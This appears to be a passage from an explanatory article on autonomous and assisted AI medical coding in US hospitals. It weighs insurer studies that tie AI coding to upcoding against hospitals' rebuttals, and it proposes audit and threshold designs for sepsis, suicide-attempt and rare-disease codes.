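On 2 October 2026, AKASA (2026), a Californian company that sells AI for hospital billing, announced what it calls the first autonomous AI platform for coding and documentation. That claim is hard to reconcile with the market, where 3M was already selling CodeAssist. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of 43 non-profit hospital organisations surveyed in autumn 2024 said they were testing or fully deploying autonomous coding.

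Other products suggest codes to the clinician. OpenEvidence, whose medical search engine many US physicians use, has added a feature that proposes procedure codes and ICD-10 diagnoses at the end of each visit. Cheryl Ericson of the consultancy Brundage Group discusses the feature in ICD10monitor's *Why AI Tools Used in the Revenue Cycle Require Human Oversight* and cites an adoption rate of 36% for AI coding products.

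Independent evidence on accuracy is scarce. In July 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and policy for Congress, published a short briefing titled *AI for Medical Notes and Coding*. It reports that few independent studies have evaluated these AI tools and that their overall effect on health spending is uncertain. Some products do not keep the recordings and transcripts behind a note, which makes the note harder for a hospital to check. GAO concludes that policymakers need more information about performance to decide how much oversight is appropriate. The briefing is not an audit, and GAO reports no accuracy tests of its own.

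The only accuracy figure in the briefing comes from an unnamed developer, which told GAO that its software was more than 95% accurate at a health system with five hospitals. GAO does not say what counted as accurate. If each code is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, every code will be right for 86% of visits with three codes and 44% of hospital stays with 16. The developer also said that the health system's emergency departments saved over $1 million a year in coding costs.

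In the Belgian study of Solventum 360, one of the few independent comparisons of a commercial product, the software and the coders often arrived at different payment groups. Either could have been wrong, but a hospital should hesitate before applying a vendor's 95% figure to inpatient stays.

### Why billing changes the costs

US payment groups for hospital stays often come in severity tiers. Hospitals receive more for a stay with a recorded complication or accompanying disease than for the same stay without one, and still more if the complication is major. A single secondary diagnosis can move a stay up a tier, so a wrong extra code can make the payer overpay, and a missed code can leave the hospital underpaid.

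Suppose a secondary code adds $3,000 to the payment. Someone who cared equally about the hospital and the insurer would consider a $3,000 overcharge as bad as a $3,000 underpayment, so the cost rule would give a threshold of 0.5. But suppose the insurer's auditors check 5% of these codes, and the hospital has to repay the $3,000 plus a penalty for each wrong code they find. A code that is certainly wrong would still earn the hospital an average of $2,850 before penalties. A hospital that considered only money would therefore add it unless the penalty exceeded $57,000.

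The 0.8 threshold in the earlier billing example is based on the assumption that a wrong code costs the hospital four times as much as a missed one. This ratio is realistic only if payers catch enough of the wrong codes.

Hospitals have legal duties that forbid this kind of calculation, but they can reach the same result unintentionally. A hospital that tries several thresholds and keeps the one with the highest revenue will tend to choose a low one for codes that raise payment. Vendors also advertise revenue. Wennberg and colleagues cite one that promises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent, from the first day.

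Training data can have a similar effect. ICD10monitor points out that vendors may train on bills as hospitals sent them or as insurers paid them. A model trained only on paid bills learns which codes insurers accept, which are not always the codes the record supports. Human review does not remove the incentive either, because the reviewer usually works for the hospital.

Even correct codes can raise spending without any change in care. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many newly captured diagnoses are legitimate but some make no difference to the patient's treatment. The payment rate for a code reflects the average cost of patients who had that code in the past. If software adds milder cases that coders used to leave out, each brings a payment meant for sicker patients until someone revises the rates.

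### The insurers' studies

In September 2026, BCBSA estimated that more intensive coding had added $942 million to its member companies' spending on hospital stays in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. About $653 million of this came from secondary diagnoses, according to Niasse (2026), *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*. The companies cover more than 100 million people, so the total is about $9 per person over the two years.

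The analysts compared changes in diagnoses with changes in treatment. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, codes for partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and codes for excess acid in the body rose by 33%. Anaemia codes also increased, but blood transfusions did not. BCBSA argues that sicker patients would have received more treatment. It adds that some of these diagnoses can be based on a single laboratory value, which software can easily find.

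BCBSA links the increase to AI because it happened as more than 60% of hospital systems started using AI coding tools. Chalker acknowledged to CNBC that several factors affect how intensively hospitals code. Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, asked why two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that she allowed for "an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding was more likely, meaning the use of codes that pay more than the patient's condition justifies.

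Wennberg and colleagues published an earlier study in March 2026 for Blue Health Intelligence, BCBSA's data partner. They used claims from April 2022 to March 2025 and called a stay complex if its payment group included a complication or accompanying disease. They compared actual costs in 2024–25 with what costs would have been if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–23 level.

In the tenth of hospitals with the largest increase, the share of complex stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8%. In the others it rose from 51.2% to 55.4%. The researchers examined one diagnosis in detail, anaemia from blood loss (D62) in women giving birth:

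| Hospitals | Anaemia code, spring 2022 | Anaemia code, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia codes grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The hospitals with fast growth started far below the others. Nearly half of their increase (3.9 of 8.3 percentage points) only brought them to the others' starting level, so part of the increase may have corrected earlier under-coding. Selecting hospitals by their growth also tends to pick those that started unusually low. The rest of the increase is more suspicious because it took them well above the other hospitals.

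The transfusion rates are weaker evidence than they seem. Doctors usually treat milder anaemia with iron, and the official US rules allow hospitals to code a secondary diagnosis that needed only evaluation or monitoring. A hospital that began to code real but mild cases would therefore produce much the same figures.

An audit of patient charts gives stronger evidence of wrong codes. At one hospital system, among the largest outliers in the country, the share of maternity stays with the anaemia code D62 rose from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. A Blue Cross Blue Shield insurer reviewed cases with its own obstetrician and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, at least 18.8% of all maternity stays there had an unjustified D62 code. However, the insurer had money at stake, and the result comes from a single extreme case. The published account also does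 not give the number of charts reviewed or establish that AI assigned the codes.

The surveys and press releases that Wennberg and colleagues cite don't show how much each hospital in their data used AI. The same paper also cites studies that found coding was already growing more intensive in 2012–2016 and 2014–2019, when people did the coding. The national estimate from the March research was about $2.3 billion, including at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care, according to the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*. Many of the questions about AI's effect on costs are still unanswered, according to Digital Health Insights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026).

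Hospitals reject the insurers' interpretation. The AHA told CNBC that the September analysis "lacks the context needed" to judge the effect of these tools, and that patients are older and have more complex conditions. In a fact sheet published the month before, it also mentioned changes in coding guidelines and the move of simpler treatment out of hospitals. Vendors say their tools correct years of under-documentation, according to LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026). A provider-side expert made a similar argument about the March study in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026).

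These explanations probably account for some of the increase, but an ageing population can hardly explain why anaemia codes tripled among women giving birth at some hospitals. The AHA also reports that the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are, rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. The index is calculated from payment groups, which depend on the codes, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

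Both sides have a financial interest, because BCBSA's members pay less when they can reject a code and hospitals earn more when it stands. AHA accuses insurers of using software to cut payments without reading the records, and says that upcoding by insurers contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans. These accusations are a reason to be wary of insurers' claims, but they do not show that hospitals' codes are right. A better study would record when each hospital adopted AI coding, compare it with similar hospitals that did not, and have independent experts check charts for both unjustified and missing codes.

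Hospitals and insurers are buying software to use against each other. The reporters Roy and S K write that hospitals say they need AI to fight back against insurers, and Whaley warns of an "administrative arms race". Complexity already accounts for $266 billion of an estimated $350 billion a year in US administrative waste, according to PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026).

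### Four test cases

Routine outpatient visits are the best case for assigning codes autonomously. Ericson explains that the diagnosis code does not directly determine what a US physician earns for a visit, so a wrong code usually does less financial damage than it would for a hospital stay. The large outpatient sum in the insurers' March estimate therefore probably comes mostly from codes for procedures and for the level of the visit. Errors in diagnosis codes still matter financially because diagnoses affect what Medicare pays private insurers for their members.

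Software could code routine visits on its own, with occasional audits, such as by recording I10 (hypertension) for a patient who came only for a blood-pressure check. But it can still be wrong about a routine visit. In the Taipei test, it chose exactly the right codes for only a third of outpatient notes, so a hospital would need a reliable way to identify the notes that the software can code correctly. Autonomy also has less benefit where physicians already enter the codes, as in Taipei, because choosing from a short list takes them little extra work.

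**Sepsis in an inpatient** is an argument for pre-selection. Sepsis is the body's dangerous reaction to infection, and experts disagree on how to define it. To record it as the main diagnosis, a coder has to establish that it was present on admission, which may take days of tests. Complication codes, such as one for an infection from a urinary catheter, can change the order of the codes. Each of these decisions can affect the payment.

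Ericson argues that current generative AI lacks the reasoning for this. She relies mainly on a study in which models assessed hypotheses from healthcare research in 2024 and 2025, which is weak evidence of how well a model codes sepsis in late 2026. The disagreement between people is a better argument, because a hospital cannot show that software is 99% accurate on sepsis if its experts do not agree on which patients had it. A person should decide, but a list of codes alone is not much help. The coder needs to see the laboratory values, the times and any contradictory notes, and may have to ask the doctor.

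Danish hospitals lack the usual financial incentive to code suicide attempts because they earn nothing extra for the code, and their coders appear to miss most cases. Relying on ordinary human coding would preserve this large undercount. For national statistics, software could count cases without anyone reviewing each record, and experts could check a random sample to correct the total for false and missed cases.

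An individual's medical record needs more care, because a false note of a suicide attempt could affect the patient for years. A clinician should confirm the code before it enters the record. At a threshold of 0.05, the Danish model flagged about 1,170 patients in the test, and checking all of them at two minutes each would take 39 hours. Pre-selection is therefore practical for this code, even if it would take too much time for all codes.

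Rare diseases are difficult both for suggesting codes and for assigning them autonomously. Software that has not learned the right code may assign the code for a more common disease with high confidence, and a coder who relies on its suggested codes may miss the rare disease too.

When a disease is rare, software that finds most of the real cases can still produce mostly false ones. Suppose the disease affects 100 patients in a million, and the software finds 90 of them but also assigns the code to 0.1% of everyone else. It then adds about 1,000 patients without the disease to the registry, and only 8% of the cases it adds are real. A specialist could check all 1,090, so rare codes are good candidates for review. Coders also need to be able to search all the code descriptions, in case the software doesn't suggest the right one.

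### Arrangements in between

A hospital can limit automatic assignment to a list of named codes. It might begin with I10 for outpatient visits and add other codes once experts have checked enough examples of each. The software has to check the rest of the record before assigning a code, because I10 is right for "HTN" but wrong for "HTN, CKD". If the software assigns I10 and leaves everything else to a coder, the coder still has to see the I10, since a later diagnosis may change it.

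**Random audits** can show when automation is no longer safe. Suppose a hospital checks 200 unreviewed records each month, and 1% of such records normally contain errors. If it investigates whenever it finds five or more records with errors, it will have a false alarm in about 5% of months. If the error rate rises to 3%, it has about a 72% chance of detecting the rise in the first month. The sample must include records with high confidence scores, and the auditors should code them before seeing the software's answer. They should also record whether each error raised or lowered the bill. If most errors favour the hospital, the threshold or the training data may be at fault, even if there are few errors.

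The hospital can also set **separate thresholds for adding and removing codes** after a person has coded a record. For example, the software might suggest a new code only if it scores above 0.9, and flag an existing one for removal only if it scores below 0.05. The coder's decision to include or omit a code that scores 0.4 would then stand. This gives weight to the coder's reading of the record while catching clear mistakes, such as I10 for a patient with kidney disease.

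These thresholds can vary with the consequences. A secondary diagnosis that raises the payment could require strong evidence and human approval, while a suicide-related code could go to a clinician on much weaker evidence. The software should search for codes to remove as carefully as for codes to add. Wennberg and colleagues describe products that scan records for additional billable diagnoses. A hospital that uses software only in this way will correct its underpayments but not its overcharges, even if every suggestion is right.
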